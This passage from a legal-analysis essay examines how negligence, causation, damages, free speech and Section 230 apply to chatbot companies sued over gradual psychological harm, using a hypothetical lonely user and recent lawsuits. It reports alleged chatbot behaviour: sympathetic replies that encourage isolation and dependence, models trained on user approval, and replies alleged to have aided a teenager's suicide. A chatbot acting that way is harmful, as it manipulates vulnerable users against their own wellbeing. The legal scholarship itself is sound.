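Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* reports that Joshi also claims negligent entrustment. That claim would help Marta little. She was lonely and tired, and a company that had to refuse service to such people would turn away many of those it helps most.

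### What does reasonable care require?

Judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave a more exact version. A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of an accident without it, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

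B < P × L

If a precaution would remove only part of the risk, P is the part it would remove.

Suppose a company could have a second model check each reply. Each check costs 1 cent and prevents an average of 0.2 cents' worth of harm. The company doesn't owe anyone this check, because it costs five times what it saves. If Marta receives 400 replies, the total risk is larger, but the cost of checking grows by the same factor. The company still doesn't owe her the checks, because they would cost $4 and prevent only 80 cents' worth of harm.

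The answer changes if the total risk grows faster than the number of replies. Suppose the check prevents 0.01 cents' worth of harm on the first reply, 0.02 cents' worth on the second, and so on up to 4 cents' worth on the 400th.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented | Does the company owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one reply, constant risk | $0.01 | $0.002 | No |
| Check 400 replies, constant risk | $4.00 | $0.80 | No |
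| Check 400 replies, rising risk | $4.00 | $8.02 | Yes, if the only other choice is no checks |
| Check only the last 300, rising risk | $3.00 | $7.52 | Yes, and it does more good for the money |

When the risk is rising, the check is worth its cost from about the hundredth reply. From then on, the company is negligent each time it sends a reply without the check, even if a reviewer who read that reply alone would find nothing wrong with it.

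It is less certain that risk rises like this when the replies break no rules, as in Marta's case. The evidence that heavy users fare worse is mostly correlational.

A plaintiff may do better to argue that the company could have aimed a precaution at the risky sessions. Suppose that 1,000 of a million sessions are heading for harm, and that a careful review costs $1 per session and prevents an average of $50 of harm in each of those 1,000. Reviewing every session would cost $1 million to prevent $50,000 of harm, which no court should require. But if an automatic check picked out 600 of the 1,000, along with 1% of the others, the company would review 10,590 sessions at a cost of $10,590 and prevent $30,000 of harm. It would owe this precaution if the automatic check cost less than about 2 cents a session.

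In his own case, Hand thought it fair to expect the bargeman aboard during the working hours of daylight, because the harbor was crowded and tugs were constantly moving the barges about, but he didn't expect him to live there. A chatbot's equivalent of those hours might be weeks of chats at three in the morning. But none of Marta's sessions was alarming, so the company would have to look across dozens of them to find her.

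The burden also includes what users lose. If each of the 9,990 people wrongly flagged would pay $2 to avoid having a stranger read their chats, the total cost rises to $30,570 and the precaution is no longer worth it. The precaution might be worth its cost again if the review were automatic and the chatbot gently redirected the conversation. Small changes in these invented numbers can reverse the result.

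Lines's lawyers also try to avoid this weighing. If a defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, California courts presume that it was careless unless it proves otherwise. The lawyers cite the ban on practicing medicine without a license and a newer statute on AI systems that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. The newer statute took effect in January 2026, months after Lines's suicide attempt, so it probably won't help him. A similar law about long conversations might help later plaintiffs a good deal.

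### Does looking make a company liable?

Chatbot companies store conversations, carry details from one to the next and score messages for danger. Plaintiffs cite these practices as evidence that the companies knew of the risks. Lines alleges that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of the dangers through its moderation systems and user data, and that Altman had remarked on how many people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. The Raines make a similar argument from the number of messages that OpenAI's system flagged.

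Knowing that long, intimate conversations harm some users is enough for the general duty of care, even if the company doesn't know that a particular user is in trouble. A company can't avoid that duty by choosing not to look for the harm. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), which Kuhl cites, the California Supreme Court considered workers who carried asbestos fibers home on their clothes. It held that employers should have known from federal safety standards that the fibers endangered workers' families, and it didn't require proof that the employers had tested the clothes.

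Knowledge of a particular user is different, because a company often gets it only by looking. If OpenAI had never scanned for violence, it would not have to explain a banned account in the Tumbler Ridge cases or defend a reinstatement in Doe's. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack. That ignorance is now part of OpenAI's defense, and a company that monitored its users less could make the same defense more often.

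A company's evidence that it took care can also be evidence that it had notice of a danger. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These totals are good evidence that the replies were careful, and the families should have to answer it. But a pharmacist who turned the same customer away 1,800 times would have learned something about the customer. The totals may have been compiled only after the shooting, in which case they show that the company could have noticed the pattern but don't show that it did.

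A company can also store a fact without knowing it. No employee read Marta's chats, and she would probably have objected if one had. But if the company's software can recall in week seven that she finds her colleagues draining, and use that to give her a more personal answer, the company can hardly claim that it had no practical way to use the same history for her safety.

Courts could give companies less reason to stay ignorant by treating monitoring as a precaution like any other. A company that could have found the risky sessions for a cent each would be careless if it chose not to look, and saying it didn't know would count against it. Courts should also give credit to a company that looked, thought about what it found and made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Otherwise lawyers will advise companies to look at as little as possible.

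### Where many acts already make one wrong

The arguments so far treat the carelessness as a failure to take a precaution. The law could also treat the replies together as a single wrong, as it already does with some other conduct. In *Aggregation and Law* (2012), Ariel Porat and Eric Posner describe two ways of combining claims. In *factual aggregation*, a court combines probabilities. If a plaintiff has two independent claims and each is 40% likely to be valid, she usually loses both, although the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. In *normative aggregation*, a court combines acts that are not wrongful enough separately to justify a remedy. Porat and Posner find that courts generally refuse to do either, with many exceptions.

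Marta needs normative aggregation, not factual aggregation, because there is no doubt about what the chatbot wrote to her. The clearest precedent is the hostile work environment claim. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the US Supreme Court distinguished these claims from claims about a single event, such as a firing. A hostile environment develops over days or years, and the claim is based on the "cumulative effect of individual acts", any one of which might not be enough to sue over. A worker who sues within the time limit for one of those acts can therefore include the earlier ones.

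The people who create a hostile environment single someone out because of her race, sex or another protected trait, and no one at the chatbot company did anything like that to Marta. The victim's employer would be a closer comparison. When the harassers are ordinary co-workers, the employer is liable if it was negligent, meaning it knew or should have known about the harassment and didn't stop it. The more serious difference is that harassment has to be unwelcome, whereas Marta welcomed every reply and kept coming back.

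Stalking laws combine acts too. Under California's criminal law, two acts can make up a course of conduct if they show "a continuity of purpose". Flowers on a doorstep can be a nice surprise, but not when they come every morning from a man the woman has asked to stay away. But the stalker must also act willfully and maliciously and make a credible threat, so the law does not cover a chatbot that gives kind replies or the people who built it.

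English law is less demanding about state of mind. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, a victim can sue for damages if the person responsible ought to have known that their course of conduct amounted to harassment. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), Ferguson had received months of bills and threatening letters for money she didn't owe. The company argued that a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal let her case go ahead and pointed out that people program computers and enter the information. So a series of automated messages can amount to a company's own wrong even if no employee meant any harm. Unlike Marta, though, Ferguson had asked for the messages to stop.

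The crime closest to what happened to Marta may be controlling or coercive behavior, which England and Wales outlawed in the Serious Crime Act 2015. Official guidance describes controlling behavior partly as isolating people from their sources of support. A partner can do this through remarks that each sound caring, such as "your sister always upsets you". The offender must know, or ought to know, that the behavior will have a serious effect on the victim. "Ought to know" covers what a reasonable person with the same information would know, which could be quite a lot for a company with seven weeks of logs.

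But the offense applies only between people who are personally connected, such as partners and relatives. The victim must also fear violence on at least two occasions, or suffer serious alarm or distress that substantially affects daily life, but Marta felt better each time she opened the app. The guidance also refers to acts *designed* to make someone dependent, and a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval may make them dependent without designing it to. The comparison would be much stronger if a plaintiff could prove that a company had set out to make users dependent.

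These wrongs show that courts can judge a series of acts together even when no single act was bad enough by itself, but not that a court should condemn a series of kind and welcome acts. Most involve someone who was hostile or who carried on after the victim asked them to stop, and this connects the acts and makes it fair to punish them together.

Industrial noise is a better comparison, because it can harm people without anyone meaning to. The English case *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) concerned shipyard workers who had gone deaf over many years. No particular hour in the yard had deafened them. The judge held that their employers had been negligent only from about 1963, when a government pamphlet on noise came out and suitable ear protection was available. The wrong was running a noisy yard year after year without handing out ear protection, so he didn't have to add up thousands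 of small wrongs. A court could treat a chatbot company in the same way, and might decide that it should have known of the danger from August 2025, when OpenAI wrote publicly about its safeguards in long conversations. But nobody has yet shown that any precaution would have protected Marta as reliably as earmuffs would have protected the shipyard workers.

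## How is cause proved and blame divided when harm builds up over months?

Marta could prove that a company ran its chatbot carelessly and still lose, because she also has to prove that the carelessness harmed her. This was easier for the shipyard workers because loud noise was a well-established cause of deafness, whereas nobody has established that seven weeks of sympathetic conversation can cause harm.

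### Would it have happened anyway?

Courts usually start with the *but-for test*, under which a defendant's conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Suppose Marta received 400 replies, and any 250 of them would have been enough to draw her away from her sister. If any one reply were removed, the other 399 would still have left her just as isolated. Under the test, then, no single reply caused her withdrawal, even though the 400 together did.

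The test is wrong to remove only one reply at a time. All the replies Marta received came from one source, like the notches that a single torturer turned in Parfit's Bad Old Days. A court should therefore remove the company's carelessness as a whole and ask how she would have fared with a carefully designed chatbot.

That comparison can also help the company, because even a careful chatbot may lead some people to withdraw. Suppose that out of 100 people in Marta's position, 30 would have withdrawn with no chatbot, 50 with a careful one and 80 with the careless one she used. Suppose also that nobody does better with the careless chatbot than with a careful one or none. If Marta is one of the 80, the chance that she would have been fine without any chatbot is 50 in 80, but the chance that a careful one would have spared her is only 30 in 80. She has to show that a careful chatbot would more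 likely than not have spared her, so on these figures alone she would lose, even though the chatbot probably did cause her withdrawal.

In 1995 a federal appeals court, applying California law, used similar arithmetic in a case about birth defects that families blamed on a morning sickness drug. It held that statistics alone could prove the drug was the cause only if they showed that the drug more than doubled the risk. In the example, the careless chatbot raises the risk from 50 to 80, which is 1.6 times the original risk and so falls short of that threshold.

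Evidence about the particular person can change the probability that the chatbot caused the harm. If Marta's messages show that she was about to phone her sister until the chatbot reassured her, a jury need not rely on averages. The transcript is probably her best evidence, because it gives her a dated record of what she was thinking each night, which few people who sue over a drug have.

### Many small exposures

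California judges tell juries to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. Conduct qualifies if a reasonable person would see it as having contributed to the harm and its role was more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. The but-for test still applies, so conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The exception is when several independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, as with Parfit's two gunmen.

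In asbestos cases, courts had to apply this test to many small exposures. Charles Rutherford, a smoker, worked at a naval shipyard, breathed dust from several manufacturers' products and died of lung cancer. Nobody could tell whose fibers had started the tumor. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that to prove causation, his family needed to show only that he was exposed to the company's asbestos and that, in reasonable medical probability, this exposure was a substantial factor in his total dose, and hence in his risk of cancer. The court let stand the jury's verdict, which assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2% of the fault.

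Marta could use much of this reasoning. She wouldn't have to identify the reply that harmed her, and the early replies that looked harmless could count toward the total. Someone who used two companies' chatbots could argue that each contributed to the harm, without working out which one finally brought it on.

But every asbestos fiber adds to the risk, whereas some of the chatbot's replies probably helped Marta. The effect of a reply also depends on what came before it, so nobody can measure a dose by counting messages. And a lonely person may use a chatbot more because she is already getting worse, whereas a tumor doesn't make a worker breathe more asbestos. The court in *Rutherford* could also take for granted that asbestos causes lung cancer, and mainly had to decide whose asbestos was to blame. In Marta's case, everyone knows whose chatbot it was, and the dispute is over whether chatbots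 cause this kind of harm at all.

California doesn't require a published study linking the particular exposure to the particular harm. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust at work for his father's lymphoma. His expert calculated that such exposure would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that it had probably contributed to the father's. The trial judge excluded this opinion because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. An appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't lose because the research is unfinished. In September 2025, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court relied on *Garner* when ruling on the experts in the social media cases.

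The same ruling describes a contrasting case, in which the courts excluded an expert's opinion that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. He had relied on one trial, though its researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and ignored other studies that found no link. An expert who relied only on the correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial would be in a similar position. Combining that correlation with the chat logs, the simulations and a plaintiff's own transcript would give the opinion a better chance of being admitted.

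### When a user dies by suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, so someone whose carelessness drove a person to despair was not liable for the death. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals case, sets out the main exceptions. A careless defendant may be liable if the carelessness produced a suicidal impulse the person couldn't control, but not if the person could still understand and control what he was doing. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress may be liable whether or not the person could control the impulse, provided the distress was a substantial factor in the death. Hospitals that take in suicidal patients are in a different position, because preventing suicide is part of their job.

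A long chat record can hurt the family's case on this point. Months of conversation may show how a user's despair deepened, but they may also show him planning and making choices, which a company could cite as evidence that he remained in control. The Raines could reply that an act isn't independent of a chatbot that helped with it, as they allege happened.

Courts increasingly ask whether suicide was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. This test is simpler and suits chatbots better. A company that trains its model to recognize suicidal users can hardly call a user's suicide unforeseeable, though the family still has to prove that the chatbot contributed to it.

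### What companies say in their defense

Earlier illness is the strongest defense in many of these cases. OpenAI relies on it in *Raine*, because Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. If he would have died at about the same time anyway, OpenAI did not cause his death. But a defendant must take its victims as it finds them, so an earlier illness doesn't rule out compensation. If the defendant made the illness worse, it owes compensation for the worsening. That part of the harm is hard to separate from the rest, because nobody can observe how the illness would have developed by itself.

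Companies also blame other things in a person's life for the harm. After losing the Los Angeles trial described below, Meta said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Teenage mental health is surely complex, but a complex problem can still have one app among its causes. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that in later cases the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. Jurors probably should hear such evidence, painful as it is, when it offers a serious alternative explanation.

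OpenAI points out that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This is effective against a claim that ChatGPT should have warned him more, because if he didn't act on 100 suggestions, it is hard to show that another would have saved him. It is much weaker against the claim that the replies in between did harm. A doctor who repeatedly refers a patient to a specialist is still responsible for the treatment he gives in the meantime. This defense would not help in Marta's case, because her chatbot never suggested that she see anyone.

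OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar everyone from using it for self-harm. These terms show what the company asked of him, but they don't stop a teenager from signing up, and a company that knows many teenagers ignore them can foresee the result. Under California law, a product's maker has to allow for foreseeable misuse. Terms that limit what a company will pay are a bigger obstacle for an adult like Marta, who broke none of the rules. Courts sometimes enforce these limits when the harm came from ordinary carelessness, but not when it was deliberate.

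### What a jury decided about social media

The closest jury test of these arguments is *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, which Kuhl presided over in Los Angeles in early 2026. The 20-year-old plaintiff had used YouTube since she was 6 and Instagram since she was 9, according to Moody's. She blamed features such as infinite scrolling for her compulsive use and for injuries including depression and suicidal thoughts.

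The jury had seven questions to answer about Meta, all of them in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). Two were about negligence:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The other five questions were about warnings. Jurors had to decide whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous for minors who used it in a foreseeable way, and that users wouldn't realize this. They also had to decide whether Meta failed to warn adequately, whether a reasonable company would have warned, and whether the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm. They answered the same seven questions about YouTube.

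The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Fortune, 2026), and on March 25 it answered yes to every question. Each vote was ten to two (Good Morning America, 2026), and nine votes are enough in a California civil case. None of the questions mentions a particular video, post or evening, so the jurors could find that years of use had harmed K.G.M. without agreeing on when the harm happened.

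They awarded her $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. The total was $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google, which owns YouTube, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026).

The percentages are weaker evidence of who was responsible than they seem, because the damages form, *Verdict Form*, let jurors divide responsibility only between Meta and YouTube, with shares that had to total 100%. The form had no line for K.G.M. or her family, so the jury never decided what share, if any, a heavy user should bear. It also had no line for TikTok or Snap, which she had sued but which settled before trial, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections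 for Big Tech* (2026) explains.

Kuhl upheld the verdict on June 9. In a ruling quoted by MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared." Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* suggests that they may challenge the evidence on causation and raise their immunity defenses.

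Later test cases have been less informative. A boy from Florida dropped his claims against Meta days before his trial was due to start in July, the Daily Journal reports. Jury selection for another trial, against Meta and Snap, began on October 28, but Meta settled before it finished, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

Meta also reached what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026. A settlement does not establish cause. But at a trial that month between Meta and four states, a lawyer had pressed the head of Instagram on how few young people used a feature that encourages breaks, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Low use suggests that the feature protected few people, and it makes it harder for any one plaintiff to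 prove that getting the feature sooner would have kept her safe. The same would be true of break prompts in a chatbot.

*K.G.M.* should encourage someone in Marta's position, since a jury accepted that a design can harm a person gradually and a judge found the evidence sufficient. But K.G.M. was a small child when she started, and her lawyers could argue that it didn't matter what she watched, whereas Marta's complaint is largely about what the chatbot wrote to her.

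### Dividing the damages

California uses *comparative fault*, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility and the court reduces the plaintiff's award by her own share. Even a plaintiff who was 90% at fault can recover 10% of her damages.

How much each defendant pays depends on the kind of loss. Any liable defendant can be required to pay all of the economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages, minus the plaintiff's share. Since 1986, under section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, each defendant has owed only its own percentage of non-economic loss, such as pain, distress and the loss of someone's company.

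Suppose one company developed the model and another offered it to Marta as a companion app. A jury finds both negligent and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to Marta. It puts her economic loss at $100,000 and her non-economic loss at $400,000. Her share of the fault reduces what she can recover for economic loss to $80,000, which she can collect from either company. For non-economic loss, the developer owes her $200,000 and the deployer $120,000.

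| Who can pay | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Marta receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies | $250,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Only the developer | $280,000 | Nothing | $280,000 |
| Only the deployer | Nothing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Only the deployer, under strict product liability | Nothing | $400,000 | $400,000 |

In the first row, the companies split the $80,000 in proportion to their fault. The last row differs because of *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court case about a bicycle with a defective part. The court held that companies in the same chain of distribution can't use the 1986 rule to divide strict liability for one defective product. In this example, Marta gains $200,000 if the chatbot is classed as a product.

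The rule could also reduce what the family of Suzanne Adams recovers, if California law governs their claims. Nobody blames her for her death, but a jury might well assign most of the fault to her son. Since she was 83, her family's loss is probably mostly non-economic, and OpenAI would owe only its percentage share of those damages.

### When the company can't pay

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities". The article also relays figures that 404 Media found in the chief executive's declaration. The company was losing $8–9 million a month in August, and its monthly revenue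 had never exceeded $5.3 million, which is less than K.G.M.'s award.

Disney had offered $20 million for Character.AI's assets, according to Law360's *Meet The Attorneys Guiding Character.AI Through Ch. 11*. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company. Injured people are then usually paid only after lenders that hold collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose those lenders and costs take $12 million of the $32 million price, leaving $20 million for creditors with claims of $200 million (these figures are invented, except the price). Each creditor would get 10 cents on the dollar. If the deployer in Marta's case were bankrupt on these terms, she would get $12,000 of the $120,000 that she couldn't collect from the developer.

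A court can also let a buyer take over a business free of old claims. State attorneys general told the Delaware court that any sale has to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Such conditions would protect future users more than those already hurt.

Creditors of a bankrupt company have to file their claims by a deadline, but someone in the third week of a spiral doesn't know that she has a claim. Asbestos makers faced the same problem, because their products made people ill decades later. Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, and its reorganization set up a trust that would also pay people who had not yet fallen ill. Congress later wrote such trusts into law for asbestos. No similar statute covers chatbots, though a bankruptcy court could set money aside for later claims.

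Plaintiffs can also seek damages from a company's investors and executives. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and courts make exceptions mainly when owners have used a company as a front. The Raines are therefore suing investors over the investors' own alleged actions in pressing for an early launch. Such involvement is hard to prove, but plaintiffs should have to prove it, since otherwise anyone with a pension fund might be liable. Executives can also be personally liable for wrongs they took part in.

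Business partners are a more promising target. In *Garcia*, the judge let claims proceed against Google as well as Character.AI, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. A partner remains liable even if the smaller company fails. In 2024, the US Supreme Court held in the bankruptcy case of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma that a bankruptcy plan can't release a company's owners from other people's claims unless those people consent. The same reasoning should protect claims against a bankrupt chatbot company's founders and partners, unless the plaintiffs have already settled.

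Insurance may pay less than plaintiffs hope. General liability policies typically cover bodily injury from an accident. An insurer can argue that harm from a deliberate design choice isn't an accident, or that distress alone isn't bodily injury. California bars insurance for punitive damages, which made up half of K.G.M.'s award. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from these policies.

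One advantage of gradual harm here is that more insurance policies may cover it. In *Montrose Chemical v. Admiral Insurance* (1995), a pollution case, the California Supreme Court held that when damage continues over several policy periods, the policies in force during any of them may apply. K.G.M.'s injuries could involve many years of policies, while Marta's seven weeks would probably fall within one policy period.

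## Do free speech and platform immunity block these claims?

Damages and insurance matter only if a case survives two defenses that can end it before trial. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet services from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment restricts only the government, but that includes courts, so it also limits the damages they can award against someone for speaking.

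If a magazine had told Marta that boundaries are healthy, she would have had no case against it. The same is probably true of every other reply she got. A company can fairly ask how 400 replies together could justify damages if a court couldn't penalize any one of them.

### Lawsuits over television, songs and games

The closest older case is *Zamora v. CBS* (1979). Ronny Zamora killed a neighbor when he was 15. He and his parents sued three television networks, claiming that years of watching violent television had made him addicted to it. Like Marta, they complained about long exposure rather than one broadcast. A federal judge in Florida dismissed the suit, partly because the duty of care they claimed would restrict what everyone else could watch.

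Courts also rejected claims over a television film, an Ozzy Osbourne song about suicide, a rap album and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Judges feared that publishers would publish only bland material if they had to pay for the reactions of their most vulnerable customers. Character.AI made the same argument in *Garcia*, telling the court that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News.

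The exceptions are narrow. The best known is incitement, which covers speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Others include defamation, fraud, true threats and speech that is part of a crime. Some of the replies alleged in *Raine* might fall under the last exception, since deliberately aiding a suicide is a crime in California. None of the replies to Marta comes close to fitting any exception. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims will probably fail unless the plaintiff can prove incitement.

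Plaintiffs may have a better chance than that suggests. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey as he drove around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station, although it had only broadcast words and had not told anyone to speed.

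Television networks and musicians address everybody at once and can't see how any one person is reacting. A chatbot writes to one user, who writes back, and it may remember their earlier conversations. That makes it more like a therapist, whose patients can sue for malpractice committed entirely in words. But a therapist has accepted a professional duty, which chatbot companies deny having.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

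In *Garcia*, Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway agreed in May 2025 that the company could assert this right on their behalf. But the company also had to show that the words were speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that "at this stage".

Conway reasoned that speech has to express something. Courts protect video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she thought Character.AI had compared chatbots to games without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett thought a platform expresses itself when it writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular message. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or about letting a language model classify posts as hateful.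 Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to these less certain cases. She might have changed her mind after hearing evidence, but the case settled first.

FIRE (2025), a free-speech group, criticized the ruling in a brief supporting an immediate appeal. It said the rights being claimed belong to the developer, who chooses the training material and feedback, and to users, whose messages shape each reply, not to the chatbot itself. Barrett had written only for herself and said only that the answer "might" be different. FIRE argued that if chatbot output isn't speech, the government could forbid chatbots to criticize officials, and nobody could sue over a chatbot's defamatory statements, because defamation requires speech.

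In July 2026 a Delaware judge let Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, go ahead with a suit against Google over false accusations of sexual assault that its chatbot Bard allegedly made. According to Claims Journal, she relied on ordinary defamation law and left the newer questions about AI for later. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's words as speech when they damage a man's reputation but not when they encourage a lonely woman to stay at home.

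Defamation also shows that a plaintiff can sometimes win damages for speech. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), however, states cannot hold publishers and broadcasters liable for defamation without some fault, such as negligence. If courts applied a similar rule to chatbots, Marta could sue for negligence over what the chatbot wrote, but not under strict product liability. That would be a sensible compromise, though she would lose the advantages of treating the chatbot as a product.

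No appeals court appears to have decided whether chatbot output is speech. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) suggests that the Tumbler Ridge cases could settle the question. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. Vandana Joshi replied that it doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

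### Is design a kind of conduct?

Plaintiffs usually answer the free-speech defense by saying that they are suing over conduct. Choosing what to reward in training, or leaving out a session limit, is an engineering decision, and the First Amendment doesn't excuse a company from ordinary safety rules because its product contains words. For example, a publisher that bound its books with toxic glue would have to compensate the readers it poisoned.

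FIRE replies that courts also protect the process of making speech, since otherwise the government could suppress a book by regulating how people write. It cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which families claimed that Roblox and other games were addictive and that the companies could have fixed the defects without changing any content. The judge compared this argument to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers and then saying that the book's content is unchanged because only a chapter heading has moved.

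The comparison works well for the question that often ends a chatbot's reply, because that question is a small cliffhanger, but less well for a session that never ends. An author doesn't know that a particular reader has been up past 3 a.m. every night this week, and the book ends at its last page. Still, the glue example is of limited help to plaintiffs, because glue hurts readers whatever is in the book, whereas Marta's chatbot affected her largely through what it wrote.

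Stalking laws, which can penalize a pattern of acts, also have to respect free speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some were alarming, but others only wished her good morning or offered to pick something up at the store. The US Supreme Court required the state to prove that he was at least reckless about whether she would find his messages threatening, but it did not require every message to be a threat. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that stalking prosecutions raise fewer free-speech concerns when they target repeated, unwanted contact.

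So the First Amendment doesn't always protect a pattern just because parts of it are harmless. But Marta wanted the contact, so she would have to argue that the company knew, or should have known, what the pattern was doing to people like her.

### Who wrote the reply?

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects Facebook from most suits over its users' posts. But the law counts anyone responsible for creating information, even "in part", as a provider of it. When a chatbot told Marta that boundaries are healthy, that sentence came from the company's own model, not from another user.

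A company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and was answering the user's prompt. Character.AI could add that users created many of its characters. These arguments might work for a reply that copies a web page, but they are weak for an original one, because a novelist also learns from other people's books and we still call her the author. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect an AI-generated poem or polemic, though his remark wasn't a ruling.

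The two defenses also undermine each other, because the more a company insists that a reply expresses its own choices, the harder it is to claim that somebody else provided it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that by relying on listeners' rights, Character.AI avoided saying whether it was publishing anything. This left it free to take either position in other cases, but in his view it also gave up some of its best arguments. He is also uncomfortable with celebrating a listener's right to receive words when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and used them for self-harm. In Marta's case, the company would invoke her rights to defeat her own claim. It could more fairly invoke the rights of its other users, who might like the chatbot as it is.

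Social media companies have used both defenses at once. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), families of people killed in a racist shooting in Buffalo blamed platforms for addicting and radicalizing the gunman. The New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed their claims against the social media companies by three votes to two. It held that Section 230 protected the companies if their recommendations counted as other people's content, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations counted as their own expression. The majority called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" result. A chatbot company will usually have only the First Amendment defense.

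### How courts separate design from content

*Bogard v. TikTok* shows how a design claim can fail. Joann Bogard and others had reported videos of choking games, drug sales and other dangerous material to TikTok and YouTube, which left most of the videos up. They claimed that the automated reporting tools were defective products because the tools had found violations in fewer than 5% of the videos, even though the violations were obvious.

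Virginia DeMarchi, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed the case in December 2025 without letting the plaintiffs amend it again. In her *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*, she found that the alleged defect was not "content-agnostic" and that the plaintiffs were calling the tools defective because they disagreed with the decisions to leave the videos up.

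To apply Section 230, DeMarchi considered where the company's alleged duty came from and what it would require. If the company could meet the duty only by moderating other people's content, the law bars the claim. She contrasted *Bogard* with a recent case in which an appeals court let plaintiffs sue Twitter for making child abuse images hard to report. Twitter could have built a simpler reporting form without moderating any posts.

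DeMarchi treated three of the companies' statements differently, including TikTok's assertion that it checked every report. She held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment would protect such statements if they were false, because the companies could stop misleading people without changing how they moderated videos. The claims failed anyway because no plaintiff had alleged relying on the statements. Her holding on false statements should still help the states suing OpenAI over its safety claims.

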